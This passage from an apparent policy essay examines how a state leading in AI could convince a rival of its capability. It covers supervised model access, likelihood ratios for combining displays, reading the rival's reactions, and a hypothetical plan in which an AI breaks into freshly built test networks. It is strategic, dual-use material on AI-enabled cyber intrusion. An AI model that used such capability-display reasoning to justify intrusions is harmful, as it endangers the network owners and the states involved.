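Under supervised access, the rival's experts question the model for a few days in a guarded room. They can follow up a suspicious answer and change the task without warning, so this check proves the most about how broad the AI's abilities are. It also reveals the most, because the experts will see how the model approaches problems, and if they can take its answers home, their laboratories may train their own models on them. The state can limit the number of questions, hide the intermediate reasoning and keep all recordings in the room,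 though each limit gives the experts another reason for doubt. They would also need proof that the answers came from the model and not from people. Cryptographers' zero-knowledge proofs might one day provide this without revealing the model.

*Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms control, explains why the two sides may struggle to agree on such arrangements. It classifies technologies by how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply they are integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Cooperation is least likely when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated, because inspectors thorough enough to catch cheating would also learn too many other secrets. Advanced AI seems to fit that description. A single test of one model is much easier to arrange than continuous inspection, because the host can decide in advance what the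 visitors will see.

### Combining displays

If one display leaves the rival in doubt, the leading state can hold more. Suppose it holds three, with likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5. If they are independent, meaning that a trick used to fake one doesn't make the others easier to fake, the ratios multiply to 60. An analyst who started with a 20% probability that the lead is real would then put it at 94%.

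But the same hidden team of experts might have produced all three. If it could fake the other two whenever it could fake the strongest, the three together are no better evidence than the strongest alone. The combined ratio is then 5, and her belief reaches only 56%.

Most cases lie somewhere between. Let q be the chance, if the claim is false, that one trick produces all three displays. Assume that a genuine system always succeeds, and that without the shared trick the three false successes are independent. Each display keeps its own ratio, Lᵢ, so the chance of faking it without the shared trick is (1/Lᵢ − q) / (1 − q). The chance of three false successes is then

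q + (1 − q) × the product of those three chances.

| Chance of one trick behind all three (q) | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 94% |
| 2% | 30 | 88% |
| 5% | 17 | 81% |
| 10% | 10 | 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% |

Even a small chance of a shared trick makes the displays much less convincing. If q is 10%, adding a fourth display as strong as the best of the three, but open to the same trick, raises her belief by less than one percentage point, whereas reducing q to 2% raises it by 17 points.

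A state with a limited budget should therefore choose displays that would take different kinds of cheating to fake. Good hackers could fake a break-in but not the solution to a famous open problem, and a secret team of mathematicians could not persuade 1,900 companies to pay for a useless product. The displays should also have different referees, because a corrupt institute that judged all of them could approve every fake.

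The displays also have to support the same claim. Mathematical proofs and software sales may both show that a state has excellent AI, but neither shows that it can break into a defended network. An analyst who multiplied their ratios together would become very sure that the state could break in, even though neither display had tested that ability.

### Signs that the rival believed it

The leading state then has to work out whether the display succeeded, but a rival that was impressed has good reason to hide it. The rival's behaviour may reveal its reaction, though each of the usual signs could also have another cause.

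| What the rival does | Innocent explanation | Stronger evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Moves money into AI or cyber defence | It had planned the increase already, or fears another country | It cuts a programme its leaders value to pay for the increase |
| Hurries to repair its defences | A real flaw needs repair whoever found it | It also rebuilds systems that the display did not touch |
| Seeks access to the model | It wants to test the claim or copy the model | It offers something valuable in return |
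| Asks for talks | It wants to gain time or look responsible | It makes a concession before the talks begin |

Several signs that a rival believed a demonstration may also have a single, different cause. A government that had already decided to make AI a priority would spend more, improve its defences and seek foreign models at the same time, whether or not it believed any particular demonstration. China did several of these things after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but they do not show what its officials thought the model could do.

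A private display makes the signs easier to interpret, because the state knows exactly when the rival learned of the capability and that nobody else did. Officials should record what the rival was doing before the display, which changes they expect to see, and by when. Otherwise they can find confirmation in almost anything. The people who planned the display will want it to have worked, so somebody else should judge the result.

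The absence of a visible reaction is only weak evidence that a rival doesn't believe the claim. Budgets take a year to change, and a rival that believes the claim may decide that nothing useful can be done, or may respond entirely in secret. If a visible reaction is 60% likely when the rival believes the claim and 30% likely when it doesn't, seeing none would lower a 50% estimate that it believes the claim to about 36%.

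### A plan for a hypothetical leader

Suppose a state is about eight months ahead of its rival in AI. It wants the rival to sign a mutual ban on AI intrusions into nuclear command systems. The rival's officials think there is a 20% chance that the leader has an AI that can break into well-defended networks, so they see no hurry. The leader gives itself four months to get the ban signed, because it expects its lead to have shrunk by then.

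In the first month, the leading state decides to demonstrate its AI's general skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, without revealing any access it already has to the rival's networks. It can repeat this demonstration on new code, and it uses a model it will replace in the spring. It also strengthens security at its data centres, asks its companies to postpone dramatic announcements, and seals its solutions to 20 named mathematical problems. Engineers who have never worked on the model build test networks, and the model breaks into about eight in ten of them within a day. The state would have postponed the plan if the model had broken into only half.

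In the second month, a senior envoy tells the rival's leader what is coming and what the leading state wants. The envoy promises that the tests will not touch nuclear systems and offers to accept the same ban and inspections. Technical officials then hand over 40 flaws in software that the rival's companies wrote within the past few weeks, with instructions for confirming and repairing each. The leading state holds back no other flaws from the same search. If this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the rival's belief should rise to 43%.

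The rival dismisses the list. Its foreign ministry says foreign hackers must have stolen the code months earlier, and it declines to discuss the ban. Within a week, however, the rival's companies repair 35 of the flaws. The repairs prove the flaws were real, but careful engineers would have fixed them whatever they thought of the AI.

The leader should take the objection seriously and offer a test that stolen code could not help it pass. Sending 400 more flaws would not answer the objection, since the same explanation would cover those too. Breaking into a real ministry would also be a mistake, because it would look like the start of an attack and the rival could credit the same hackers.

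It proposes that the rival build ten new networks, finish them the night before the test, and let the AI attack them for a day while observers from two other countries watch both teams. The AI passes if it gets into at least six. A genuine system with an 80% chance of getting into each network would pass 97% of the time, while hidden experts with a 30% chance would pass about 5% of the time. A pass is therefore about 20 times as likely if the system is genuine, and would raise the rival's belief that it is genuine from 43% to 94%. If the rival's analysts think the same experts could also have found the 40 flaws, the list of flaws adds no evidence, and a pass would raise their belief only to about 84%.

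A failure would leave the rival's belief below 3%. The leader accepts that risk because its rehearsals suggest failure is unlikely. It agrees beforehand that the observers will give both governments the full result either way.

The rival may still refuse the test, even if it believes the claim, because it may fear having to admit the result. The leader can then run the same test on networks built by the two observing countries and send the rival the logs. If the rival's models later begin to solve the sealed problems, the leader can unseal its own solutions to show how far ahead it was. The rival can study the logs and the solutions without having agreed to anything.

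If the rival is still unconvinced at the end of the fourth month, the leader stops showing its capabilities. The harm from revealing more secrets and causing more alarm would probably outweigh any gain in belief. The leader can still propose the ban on its merits, since both states would be safer if neither put AI in its nuclear command systems, regardless of which had the better AI.
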